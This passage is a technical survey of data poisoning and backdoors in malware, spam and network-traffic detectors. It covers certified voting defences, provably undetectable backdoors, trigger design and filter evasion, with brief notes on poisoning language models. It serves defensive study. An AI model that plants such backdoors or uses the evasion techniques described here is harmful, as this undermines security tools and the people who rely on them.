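max over P of A(θ*), where θ* = arg min over θ of L(θ, D ∪ P).

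D is the defender's honest training data and P is the set of samples the attacker adds, so the defender trains on D ∪ P. θ stands for the model's weights. L is the training loss, which measures how badly a model with those weights fits the data, and θ* is the set of weights with the lowest loss. A is the attacker's score for the finished model. The attacker can choose only a P they could actually supply, for instance at most 50 files, each with the label antivirus engines would give it.

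Biggio and colleagues studied a simple case. P was a single mislabelled sample, the model was a support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin), and A was the model's loss on 500 held-out samples. In principle, an attacker has to retrain the model to score each candidate sample, which is slow. But a trained support vector machine satisfies known equations, and the team used these to calculate how the model would shift if the poisoned sample changed slightly. They then repeatedly changed the sample in the direction that increased the loss most.

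Biggio and colleagues tested their attack on pictures of handwritten digits, with 100 training images. In the runs they present, adding one malicious image, about 1% of the training data, raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. A randomly chosen image with a wrong label raised it far less. The attacker in this experiment knew the whole training set, which they admit is generally unrealistic, though they suggest that similar data from the same source could stand in for it. They also named honeypots, decoy machines that collect malware, as a way to get poisoned data into a training set.

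The formula also describes a backdoor if A is defined differently. For example, A could be the share of malware carrying the trigger that the model labels harmless, minus a penalty for mistakes on ordinary files, which would reveal the attack. The 15 files with the font notice in the earlier example are one solution to such a problem, though not the smallest.

An attack found this way proves that a given amount of poison is enough against a given model, but not that a smaller amount would fail. The attacker's score usually has many local maxima, and the search may stop at a low one. A defender who wants to know how much poison is harmless needs a proof that covers every possible P.

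### A guarantee from counting votes

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found a training scheme for which such a proof is short. The defender splits the training data into k parts using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each sample into a number. Each sample goes into the part given by the remainder when its number is divided by k. The defender then trains a separate model on each part, and the models vote on every new input.

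A sample's hash depends only on that sample, so adding a file changes one part and leaves the other k − 1 as they were. If training is deterministic, meaning that the same data always produces the same model, the models trained on those k − 1 parts also stay the same. The added file can therefore change only one vote, however the attacker designed it. Levine and Feizi made training deterministic by sorting the samples in each part and fixing the random seeds.

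A changed vote can take one from the winner and give one to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. With two classes, this gives

added samples tolerated = (winner's votes − loser's votes − t) ÷ 2, rounded down.

The term t accounts for ties. Levine and Feizi number the classes and give a tied vote to the class with the lower number, so t is 0 if the winner has the lower number and 1 otherwise.

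Suppose a vendor trains 100 models on a million files and makes "malicious" the lower-numbered class, so that the detector blocks a file when the vote is tied. If 80 models call a file malicious and 20 call it harmless, adding 30 samples to the training data can at worst produce a 50–50 tie, and the detector still blocks the file. With 31, the attacker could get the file through. If the models instead vote 80 to 20 that a file is harmless, the result is guaranteed against only 29 added samples, because a tie would block the file. Thirty files are 0.003% of the training set. Altering an existing file counts as a removal plus an addition, so a margin that covers 30 added files covers 15 altered ones.

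The guarantee can never exceed half the number of models, however large the training set is. A vendor who collects ten million files and still trains 100 models gets no more protection in absolute terms. That matters because experiments on language models have found that a near-constant number of poisoned documents can be enough as the training set grows. Training more models raises the ceiling, but each then learns from less data. Levine and Feizi measured the cost on three sets of images:

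| Training data | Models | Accuracy of the vote | Added or removed images tolerated* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000) | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (60,000) | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| Traffic signs (39,209) | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs (39,209) | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 everyday objects (50,000) | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 everyday objects (50,000) | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

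*The largest number at which the vote is both correct and guaranteed for half of the test images.

On the two harder tasks, adding models weakened the guarantee because each model became too weak to agree with the rest. Malware detection is probably closer to these tasks than to recognising handwritten digits. Severi and colleagues estimate that a satisfactory classifier needs tens to hundreds of millions of files, which suggests that a vendor could not split its data among many models.

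Levine and Feizi got much higher figures from a variant that assumes the attacker can change labels but not samples. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 models, it tolerated 392 changed labels at 89.02% accuracy. This variant would suit a company worried about an outside labelling service, but not one that trains on a threat feed, where strangers supply the files.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes an extension that strengthens the guarantees by reusing each sample in a planned way. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture is true, both the original method and the extension come within a constant factor of the best possible robustness, provided their models learn from as few examples as any model can. There may therefore be little room for improvement, although a constant factor can still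 be large in practice.

The guarantee extends to backdoors, because the models vote on a file with a trigger as they would on any other input. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that this holds only if the trigger does not already fool models trained on clean data. If it does, the attack is evasion, and cleaning the training data won't help.

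For a malware vendor, the weak point is the assumption that the attacker stays within the limit on poisoned files. Someone who can upload 30 files to a threat feed can probably upload 300, and neither number would stand out among the roughly 560,000 new malware samples that appear each day. Once an attacker exceeds the limit, even a wide voting margin may be wrong, because 70 poisoned files could turn a 90–10 verdict of "malicious" into an 80–20 verdict of "harmless" that looks safe. The models must also be independent of one another. If all 100 start from the same pretrained model, tampering with that model can change every vote.

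### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A vendor who controls training can use a voting scheme. The buyer of a finished model can't, and the supplier may be the attacker. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, studied this situation. Their malicious supplier delivers a model and keeps a secret key, with which they can alter an input slightly and change the model's answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test, the difference

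|Pr(the test flags a backdoored model) − Pr(the test flags an honest model)|

is negligible, where Pr stands for probability. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. A buyer who used such a test would do no better than by guessing.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved two versions of the result, which differ in what the buyer can see. In one, the buyer can only send the model inputs and read its answers, as with a detector that runs on the supplier's servers. The supplier adds a digital signature check alongside the original model. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify with the matching public key. If part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the check replaces the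 model's answer with the one the supplier wants. Otherwise, the original model's answer is unchanged.

This method can backdoor any model. It requires only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on the same assumption. No efficient search can find even one input on which the original and the backdoored model disagree.

Random testing helps little against a simpler version of the backdoor that uses a checksum in place of the signature. If the checksum has 64 bits, an input chosen without knowledge of the secret triggers the backdoor with probability 1 in 2⁶⁴. A buyer who tried a million such files would have about one chance in 18 trillion of triggering it. But a buyer who can read the weights may well notice the added checksum, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide in this construction.

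In the other version the buyer sees everything, including the weights and the training data. Here the proof covers only networks with one hidden layer of random features. The weights of that layer are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the final layer. For one such design, called random Fourier features, the model's verdict is

the sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

x is the input as a list of numbers, gᵢ and bᵢ are the random weights, and wᵢ are the trained ones. The supplier trains honestly but cheats when generating the gᵢ. They choose a secret list of numbers, s, and draw each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s almost always falls very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to any input then shifts every angle by half a turn. Each cosine changes sign, and so do the sum and the verdict.

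To a buyer without s, the gᵢ look like ordinary random numbers. Telling the two apart would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. Goldwasser and colleagues assume this is infeasible because the problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Designers of quantum-resistant encryption also rely on those lattice problems being hard. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for networks of ReLU units, a more common type of hidden unit, under a different assumption about how hard it is to find hidden patterns in random data.

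Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the Fourier version with two free Python libraries, which shows that an attacker wouldn't need specialised cryptographic software. Their statistical tests found no difference between clean and backdoored models. A handful of such results would be weak evidence alone, and the proof remains the main reason to think the backdoor is undetectable.

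### How far the result reaches

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors escape every efficient test. Their proof does not cover ordinary backdoors, some of which practical scanners do find. They suggest that a backdoor made by poisoning the data would probably not meet their standard for undetectability, because poisoned samples tend to leave statistical traces. Their attacker is a supplier who controls training or edits the model, so the theorem does not apply to someone who uploads files to a threat feed.

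When the weights are visible, the 2022 proofs don't cover the models that security companies mostly use, such as boosted decision trees or assistants built on Llama. The secret change s, which acts as the key, must also produce a valid input. Adding s to a list of numbers is easy, but a malware author needs a working program whose features have shifted by exactly s. Anyone who obtains an input both before and after the change can recover s by subtracting one from the other.

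Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, raise a more damaging objection to the Fourier construction. They argue that someone without the key can efficiently find altered inputs that work at least as well as the supplier's. If so, the backdoor gives its owner no advantage over ordinary evasion.

Their own construction avoids this problem and works in deep networks. The holder of the key can produce pairs of very different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical, which no one without the key can do efficiently. Even a tester with unlimited computing power would have only a small chance of telling the backdoored model from a clean one. But the construction requires a design that few people would choose for a security product by accident. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later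 layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much.

Others have tried to plant undetectable backdoors in the kinds of networks that people use. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, planted backdoors in pretrained image classifiers, with success rates of 93.5% to 99.6% on CIFAR-10, and proved them undetectable under an assumption like the one for ReLU networks. Their proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has random noise added. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that normal training would not produce this noisy copy. The objection is a good one, and it matters in practice. If the original is public, a buyer can compare the two files and see that someone has changed the weights, whatever the purpose. Eggen and colleagues offer their own method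 for modern image classifiers, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

An earlier construction by Kalavasis and colleagues also covers some language models. Bogdanov and colleagues consider it inefficient and far from practical, and object that even its models without a backdoor must contain deliberately scrambled circuits, which makes them less natural. So for the large pretrained models that security assistants are built on, nobody has shown a practical backdoor that provably escapes a buyer who can inspect the weights, nor has anyone shown that inspection would find every backdoor.

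### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested averaging the model's answers over several copies of each input, each with random noise added, which removes the effect of small malicious changes. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change. A supplier who knows how much noise the buyer will add can design the backdoor to use a larger change.

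Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor either. The 2022 paper includes a proof that a supplier can rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same answers but standard training no longer changes it. A buyer fine-tuning such a network would soon notice that it wasn't learning, but most natural versions of the signature check survive fine-tuning even without this rebuilding.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare a better approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The buyer queries the model on other inputs and uses those answers to work out what the answer to the suspicious input should be, without ever relying on the model's own answer to it.

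Suppose a risk score should equal 2x + 1, where x is a file's only feature. The supplier's model is accurate except at x = 10, where a backdoor makes it return 0 instead of 21. The buyer queries the model at two random values, say 3 and 5, and gets 7 and 11. The line through those answers gives the correct score of 21 at x = 10. With many features, the buyer chooses random points on a line through the suspicious input, repeats the procedure, and takes the median so that an occasional wrong answer does no harm. An attacker can defeat averaging over nearby inputs by corrupting the model's answers all around one chosen input, but can't corrupt them everywhere without ruining the model's accuracy.

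The method needs no access to the weights and does not depend on the supplier's honesty. But the correct answers must nearly follow a simple rule, such as a linear function or a polynomial (or, for some yes-or-no questions, a rule with a few dominant patterns). For the linear and polynomial methods, ordinary inputs must also be spread evenly over a known region. Malware does not obviously meet either condition.

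Small errors in the supplier's model also grow quickly. With the basic linear method and the 2,568 features of EMBER2024, a score would be accurate to within 0.1 only if the supplier's model were accurate to within about 0.000002 on most inputs. An improved version reduces this growth under stronger assumptions, but Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary.

### What a buyer can certify by testing

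If a model makes no mistakes in an ordinary acceptance test on a million randomly chosen files, a buyer can be 95% confident that its error rate on such files is below about three in a million. This limit does not apply to files containing an attacker's trigger, because the attacker makes those deliberately.

A buyer who can only query a model therefore can't certify that it has no backdoor, whatever the model's design and however many queries they send, unless a basic assumption of cryptography is false. Access to the weights helps, because the buyer can then spot crude additions and compare the model with a public original. Even then, a clean result doesn't prove that the model has no backdoor. Testing is still worthwhile because a real attacker may well use an ordinary backdoor, and finding one gives the buyer good reason to reject the model.

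Stronger assurance has to come from how the supplier trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs that a supplier ran an agreed training procedure correctly. The supplier must also not be free to choose the random numbers used in training, or it could cheat exactly as in the Fourier construction. The buyer could supply them, the supplier could prove that they came from an honest source, or a group of servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them jointly. Proving the training run takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The approach is also better suited to a buyer who rents computing power than to one who pays for a vendor's expertise and private data. Like the signature on a model file, the proof would still be valid if the supplier had honestly trained on a poisoned threat feed.

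## Experiments on malware, network and email detectors

A vendor can follow an agreed training procedure exactly and still train on an attacker's files. Researchers have recreated this situation many times by adding poisoned samples to a public dataset, training a detector on it and testing whether the detector's classifications change. These experiments measure damage to the detector's ability to classify samples correctly, and they do not harm the computer that runs it.

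Most papers give the amount of poison as a share of the training set, which doesn't show how many files an attacker would have to supply. The original EMBER dataset has 600,000 labelled training files, so a poisoning rate of 1% means 6,000 files. In a commercial dataset of 100 million files, the same rate would mean a million.

Nearly all of this work concerns poisoned data rather than tampered models. Severi and colleagues argue that security companies are risk-averse and prefer to train their classifiers in-house, so an attacker's most realistic option is to poison the training data. That is plausible for malware classifiers, but the focus on poisoned data means the experiments provide little evidence about detectors built on a third party's pretrained model.

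### Backdoors in malware classifiers

Severi and colleagues tested clean-label poisoning through a threat feed, an approach that later research followed. In this attack, every poisoned file is a harmless program that contains the trigger and is correctly labelled as harmless.

The hard part is choosing a trigger that the classifier will learn from a small number of files. The team used SHAP, a method for explaining a model's output. For each file, SHAP divides the classifier's score into contributions from individual features:

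score = baseline + contribution of feature 1 + contribution of feature 2 + …

A positive contribution pushes the score towards "malicious" and a negative one towards "harmless". Adding up the contributions over many files shows which features the classifier relies on and where it has little evidence for either label.

Severi and colleagues built two kinds of trigger from this information. A conspicuous trigger sets influential features to values that are rare or are of little use to the classifier, so few genuine files contradict the poisoned ones. A blended trigger copies a combination of values that many harmless files share, which makes the poisoned files harder to spot.

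The table gives a selection of their results. The success rate counts only malware that a clean copy of the detector recognised.

| Training data | Detector | Features the attacker could change | Poisoned files | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER (Windows programs) | LightGBM | Any (8 used) | 1,500 (0.25%) | 69% |
| EMBER | LightGBM | Any (8 used) | 6,000 (1%) | 97% |
| EMBER | Neural network | Any (32 used) | 6,000 (1%) | 95% |
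| EMBER | LightGBM | 17 | 6,000 (1%) | 44% |
| EMBER | Neural network | 17 | 6,000 (1%) | 59% |
| Contagio (PDF files) | Random forest | 30 | At most 150 (1.5%) | 79% |
| Drebin (Android apps) | Linear support vector machine | 30 | At most 2,580 (2%) | 57% |

Routine testing would not have exposed the EMBER attacks. LightGBM's accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, and its false alarm rate rose by less than 0.1 points.

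The neural network was harder to attack than LightGBM. With a conspicuous trigger of 16 features and 6,000 poisoned files, the attack succeeded against LightGBM almost every time but against the network only 63% of the time. Adding poisoned files did not help, as the share of triggered malware that the network missed fell from 79% with 3,000 poisoned files to 46% with 12,000. Enlarging the trigger had more effect than adding poisoned files.

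The 97% result assumes that an attacker can set any feature to any value seen in harmless files, which real programs don't allow. Most EMBER features are hashed. Hashing reduces a huge range of strings and names to a fixed number of counts, and it is hard to work backwards from a desired count to a working program. Many of the remaining features depend on one another. Of the 2,351 features, the team found 17 that its tool could change freely.

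Under this restriction, conspicuous triggers succeeded between 41% and 59% of the time in the tests with 1% poisoning for which Severi and colleagues give exact figures. Against LightGBM, doubling the poison to 12,000 files offset the restriction. A much weaker attacker, with a fifth of the training data, a blended trigger and no access to the vendor's model, reduced detection by about 11% with 6,000 files and about 40% with 24,000. These figures are a better guide to the danger than the 97%, because a real attacker has to upload actual programs.

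The team also tested whether programs still worked with the LightGBM trigger inserted. It tried to add the trigger to 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs, then ran the results in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does. It succeeded with 75 of the harmless programs, and the sandbox classified all 75 as harmless. Of the 100 malicious programs, 47 carried the trigger and still behaved maliciously. Most of the failures occurred because the file was already larger than the fixed size the trigger required. An attacker with plenty of programs to choose from could discard those files.

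### What filtering removed

Severi and colleagues then tried to clean the poisoned training set with three filters. Isolation Forest flags files that a few random cuts through the data can separate from the rest. HDBSCAN finds tight clusters, which poisoned files might form because they share a trigger. Spectral signatures finds the main direction in which the files differ and removes the files at the extreme of that direction. The results below are for LightGBM, with 6,000 poisoned files and the 17 editable features.

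| Trigger | Filter | Poisoned files removed | Harmless files removed | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | Isolation Forest | 6,000 | 11,480 | 44% | 1% |
| Conspicuous | HDBSCAN | 3,372 | 93,430 | 44% | 29% |
| Conspicuous | Spectral signatures | 961 | 44,999 | 44% | 33% |
| Blended | Isolation Forest | 204 | 8,927 | 17% | 16% |
| Blended | HDBSCAN | 1,607 | 115,282 | 17% | 16% |
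| Blended | Spectral signatures | 328 | 45,000 | 17% | 21% |

Isolation Forest caught every file with the conspicuous trigger but also removed about 4% of the harmless training files, a loss that many vendors could accept. HDBSCAN removed about a third of the harmless files and still left much of the poison. Losing that many harmless files would be serious for a vendor, since vendors struggle to collect varied harmless software.

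No filter worked against the blended trigger, but that trigger let only 17% of malware through even before filtering, so stealth made the attack much less effective. The team also made detection easier for Isolation Forest by running it on only the 32 most important features, which assumed that the defender knew what kind of feature the attacker would choose. When they ran it on all the features, it found about 1% of the poisoned files.

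### Hiding one program or one family

Most criminals don't need a backdoor that hides every piece of malware carrying its trigger. Two groups studied whether a narrower attack would be harder to notice.

Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, tried to hide a single malicious file by poisoning a malware detector's training data. They began with a check that any vendor could run, which tests the detector after each retraining on 20 samples from each of 234 malware families and raises an alarm if detection of any family falls by more than 20 percentage points. It caught about 99% of attacks that aimed to hide a whole family. An attack on one file would leave the rest of the family detectable, so the check would miss it.

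One attack added a small marker to harmless training files, without changing how they ran, and added the same marker to the malicious file it was meant to hide. It used harmless files that already resembled the malicious one. On EMBER, hiding the malicious file completely took poison equal to an average of 7.5% of the training set (45,000 files) against a neural network and 8.7% (52,200 files) against LightGBM. About half as much was enough to halve the detection rate. Accuracy on ordinary files fell by less than one percentage point. At 8% poison, the detectors also missed several real samples of the WannaCry ransomware that carried the marker.

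Those are very large numbers of files, and Shapira and colleagues concede that a fully successful attack in practice might need a few million. They suggest that a large botnet could upload the files under many identities, or that the attacker could hide the trigger in a contribution to a popular code library and let honest developers spread it in their own products. The second idea is ingenious because the poisoned files would be genuine software from reputable companies. But the team tested only a rough equivalent, marking randomly chosen files, and the attack worked less well.

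It is also unclear how narrow the attack was, because the team checked for side effects by testing malware without the trigger, a test that any successful backdoor would pass.

In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested whether other people's malware could use an attacker's trigger. They observed that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone's work but their own. Programs by one author usually share features, so the team searched for a trigger that would complete that pattern. Malware from the chosen family would look harmless to the detector once it carried the trigger, while other malware carrying it would still look malicious.

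The experiment tested a neural network with one hidden layer, using 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016. Poisoned apps made up 0.1% of the training set, or about 100 of roughly 100,000. Across ten malware families, the trigger hid between 74% and 98% of the chosen family, but also between 9% and 66% of other malware. Some families resembled malware in general too closely for any trigger to single them out. Accuracy on ordinary apps hardly changed.

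The attack remained effective when Yang, Chen and colleagues assembled the triggers from code extracted from real harmless apps. In tests on three malware families, these triggers hid 79% to 93% of the chosen family's samples and 4% to 42% of other malware. The attack's success rate also stayed at 88% or higher when the defender already had two-thirds of the family's samples, correctly labelled as malicious.

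The selective backdoor was much harder to detect. The team used a detector called MNTD, which trains thousands of small models, some clean and some with random backdoors, and learns to tell them apart. Its score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. MNTD scored 0.92 against the blended trigger of Severi and colleagues at a 4% poisoning rate. It scored 0.96 against a conventional backdoor in the Android detector, but only 0.52 to 0.55 against the selective one.

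That is good evidence that a selective backdoor can escape a method that finds ordinary ones, but weaker evidence that no method could find it, because MNTD was not designed for selective backdoors. Yang, Chen and colleagues suggest scanning one malware family at a time, but note that an attacker could respond by splitting a family into smaller groups.

### Retests and stronger attacks in 2026

These attacks and their datasets are now several years old. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach of Severi and colleagues on two generations of EMBER data. They trained LightGBM on 120,000 files from the 2018 version and on 208,000 64-bit Windows programs from EMBER2024. A 1% poisoning rate corresponds to about 1,200 poisoned files in the first set and 2,080 in the second.

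Some runs put the trigger in randomly chosen harmless files, and others put it in harmless files that resembled malware. The last column of the table shows how much of the poison Isolation Forest found in the runs that used malware-like files.

| Dataset | Trigger | Success, random files | Success, malware-like files | Poison found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER 2018 | Conspicuous (rare values) | 78% | 98% | 100% |
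| EMBER 2018 | Blended | 47% | 87% | 0% |
| EMBER 2018 | New compromise | 29% | 79% | 1% |
| EMBER2024 | Conspicuous (rare values) | 16% | 99% | 100% |
| EMBER2024 | Blended | 7% | 72% | 3% |
| EMBER2024 | New compromise | 11% | 99% | 10% |

On the newer data, the attack largely failed with random files. The team tried eight methods for setting the trigger's values, and none hid more than about 17% of malware. The cause is uncertain because the two datasets differ in their features and program types as well as in age. But a success rate from the older EMBER data can't be assumed to hold for a newer detector.

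Choosing malware-like files reversed the result, probably because of how training corrects errors. With the usual measure of error for a two-way classifier, a harmless file affects training in proportion to the probability of malware that the model gives it. A file with a probability of 0.01 has almost no effect, because the model already classifies it correctly, while one with a probability of 0.5 has 50 times as much. If files like the second all carry the trigger, the model can reduce its error by treating the trigger as a sign of safety.

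The "new compromise" in the table is a trigger that Utomo and colleagues built from uninformative values that also tend to occur together in harmless files. On EMBER2024, it worked as well as the conspicuous trigger, and the filter missed about 90% of the poison. It improves on the older blended trigger, which was stealthy but had a much lower success rate. The team used only features that an attacker could plausibly edit, 17 on the older data and 19 on the newer. But it changed only the numbers that describe each file and did not build working programs, so the 99% does not show how many real programs could carry the trigger and still run.

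Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, used actual program files to attack MalConv and MalConvGCG, two neural networks that read a program's raw bytes instead of a list of features. They fine-tuned public versions of both models on 32,000 files, of which 320 (1%) were poisoned.

A plain trigger mostly failed, with average success rates of 5% against MalConv and 10% against MalConvGCG. Using 3,200 poisoned files raised these only to 31% and 27%. The team then made its own malware-like files rather than picking existing ones. It altered unused parts of harmless programs until the target model rated them as probable malware, then added the trigger. With 320 such files, success against MalConv rose to 65% or 73%, depending on where the alterations were made, but success against MalConvGCG reached only 14%.

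The second model, MalConvGCG, was still vulnerable to a combined attack. When Xin and colleagues combined their altered files with a trigger that other researchers had optimised for such attacks, the success rate exceeded 99%, compared with 65% for the optimised trigger alone. A detector's resistance to one attack may therefore be weak evidence that it will resist another.

To test whether antivirus engines would flag harmless programs made to look malicious, the team uploaded 100 samples of each type to VirusTotal, with a note explaining what they were. Only 1% met the EMBER2024 standard for malware, which is detection by at least five products. Some of the rest would have been discarded rather than labelled harmless, because EMBER2024 drops files with one to four detections and the samples averaged about 0.5 detections each.

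Xin and colleagues also tried three defences from research on image recognition. The first checked files as they reached the trained detector and stopped none that carried the trigger. The second removed parts of the network that ordinary files barely activate, which lowered the attack's success rate against MalConv from 95% to 89%. The third tried to isolate the poisoned files during training. It found none of the 320 in MalConv's training set and 8 in MalConvGCG's, and it left both detectors close to useless on ordinary files.

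The success rates don't reflect how many queries the attack needs. The search used about 1,000 scored versions of each file, or roughly 320,000 queries for 320 files. The attacker also needs the detector's numerical score. A product that reports only "block" or "allow" would give the search much less information.

### Spam filters that learn from incoming mail

Email filters are simpler to poison because anyone can send the victim a message. A filter that retrains on its user's mail will also learn from the attacker's messages, and the attacker may want it to block legitimate mail rather than let unwanted mail through.

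Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes 2004 tests in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The share of blocked messages that were actually spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) developed the idea into a deliberate attack on SpamBayes, an open-source filter. They made it useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. The attack consisted of spam loaded with huge dictionaries, as Mason (2008) explains in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list. Every poisoned message was correctly labelled as spam, so this too was clean-label poisoning.

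An invented example shows why so little was enough. Suppose a filter has learned from 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and scores each word by

spam score = s ÷ (s + h),

where s is the share of spam that contains the word and h is the share of legitimate mail that contains it. The word "orchard" has appeared in 1 spam message and 10 legitimate ones, so its score is about 0.09, which counts in a message's favour. The attacker now sends 100 messages that each contain a whole dictionary. "Orchard" has appeared in 101 of 5,100 spam messages, and its score jumps to 0.91. Thousands of other uncommon words change in the same way, and ordinary mail begins to look like spam.

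The attack has little effect on very common words because they appear in so much of the legitimate mail used to train the filter. If "meeting" appears in 2,000 of the legitimate messages, 100 poisoned messages can raise its score by no more than about 0.05. The attacker gains most where the training data contains few examples, as with the malware classifiers.

Nelson and colleagues also showed a focused version of the attack that stops a victim from receiving a particular message. For instance, an attacker who could guess the wording of a rival's bid might send spam containing the same words so that the filter blocks the bid. The team also proposed two defences. As a measure of risk, the result is now mainly of historical interest, because a small filter trained on one person's mail differs greatly from a large provider's system. It does show that poisoning can block legitimate mail, a harm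 that a success rate for hidden malware would not measure. Spammers have also tried to corrupt Gmail's filter.

### Detectors that learn from network traffic

Some intrusion detectors learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it. They need regular retraining because normal traffic changes, and an attacker can exploit this retraining by changing the traffic slowly.

Suppose a detector raises an alarm when traffic exceeds last week's level by more than 10%. An attacker who suddenly doubles the traffic will set it off. One who adds 5% every week never will, yet after 15 weeks the traffic has more than doubled and the detector accepts the new level as normal. (Real detectors follow many measurements at once, but gradual change can mislead them for the same reason.)

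In 2009, Rubinstein and colleagues studied the poisoning of detectors that used principal component analysis, which summarises network traffic by its main patterns of variation. Severi and colleagues recount that the proposed remedy came from robust statistics, which limit the influence of a few unusual readings. If nine readings are 100 and one is 1,000, the average is 190 but the median is still 100. This works well against a small amount of poison but offers less protection against a patient attacker who has contaminated most of the readings, because then the median moves too.

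A year earlier, Cretu and colleagues had trained many small models on separate portions of traffic and used the models' votes to clean the training data. Levine and Feizi later based their proof on a similar setup.

Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, planted backdoors in classifiers that label network traffic as normal or malicious. They used records of a botnet, a group of infected computers, from a university network. The classifiers worked from summaries of each machine's connections over 30-second periods, such as the number of connections and the bytes sent, rather than the content of messages. The attacker could add connections to the traffic but could not remove or change existing ones or alter the labels.

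The trigger was a short sequence of extra connections. It hid up to 70% of malicious records from a detector built on decision trees when 0.1% of the training records were poisoned, and it hid 95% when 1% were poisoned. A neural network was again more resistant. Performance on clean traffic declined only slightly. Isolation Forest, which had caught the conspicuous malware triggers, was almost useless here, even though the team trained it on traffic known to be clean.

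The attack's success depended heavily on how the detector represented traffic. Against a neural network that received its input from an autoencoder, a model that learns to compress and reconstruct data, the attack succeeded only 7% of the time with 1% poison and 63% with 10%. The autoencoder had learned to reproduce traffic in general rather than to separate good from bad, which may have weakened the link between the trigger and the detector's classification. The result is promising for defenders, but it comes from one dataset and an attack that the team had designed for a different kind of input.

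Severi, Boboila and colleagues acknowledge obstacles an attacker would face on a real network. A trigger may be split between two time windows, and some of the artificial connections their method generates might be impossible under the rules of TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. The attacker also needs software that can produce the right connections in traffic the defender will record as normal. That probably means already controlling a machine on the network, so the backdoor would help an intruder stay hidden more than get in.

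### From the laboratory to a vendor's pipeline

The malware attacks differ in what they require of the attacker, and an attack with a low poisoning rate can still depend on the attacker knowing a lot.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | Poison in the experiment | Same share of 100 million files | Malware that escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severi and colleagues | The features; also the model and data in the strongest version | 6,000 of 600,000 | 1 million | Any with the trigger |
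| Shapira and colleagues | The features, but not the model | 45,000 of 600,000 | 7.5 million | One chosen file |
| Yang, Chen and colleagues | The features, data and model design; less in some tests | About 100 of 100,000 | 100,000 | Mostly one family |
| Xin and colleagues | The detector's scores before its update | 320 of 32,000 | 1 million | Any with the trigger |

The fourth column assumes that an attacker needs the same share of a larger dataset. Its figures could be too high, since a fixed number of files might be enough whatever the dataset's size, as some experiments on language models suggest. None of these malware studies settles the question, because none repeats an attack on progressively larger training sets. The difference matters because almost anyone could upload a few hundred files, whereas a million harmless programs with a shared peculiarity would be expensive to produce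 and might attract attention.

A real attacker also has to get the poisoned files through the vendor's selection process. If a vendor sampled its uploads, as EMBER2024 did, and kept one eligible file in ten, an attacker who wanted 6,000 poisoned files in the training set would have to upload about 60,000.

Vendors may also use allow-lists, which record software known to be safe, or give more weight to programs from established publishers. Either practice could keep anonymous uploads out of the harmless class, but vendors can't rely only on these practices because they also need examples of the custom software that many companies use. The experiments did not include such controls, so they can't show how many poisoned samples would have got past them. The lack of human review is a smaller flaw because analysts see only a tiny fraction of incoming files, though they might notice a sudden batch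 of similar uploads.

The malware researchers also generally did not test how long a backdoor lasts. They trained a detector once on poisoned data and tested it straight away, whereas a vendor retrains repeatedly. A backdoor might fade as clean files arrive, or persist for as long as the poisoned ones stay in the archive. Yang, Chen and colleagues divided their apps at random rather than by date, to keep changes in malware from affecting the results. This sensibly isolates the effect of the poison, but it does not test whether the trigger would still work on the following year's malware and detector, as a criminal would need it to.

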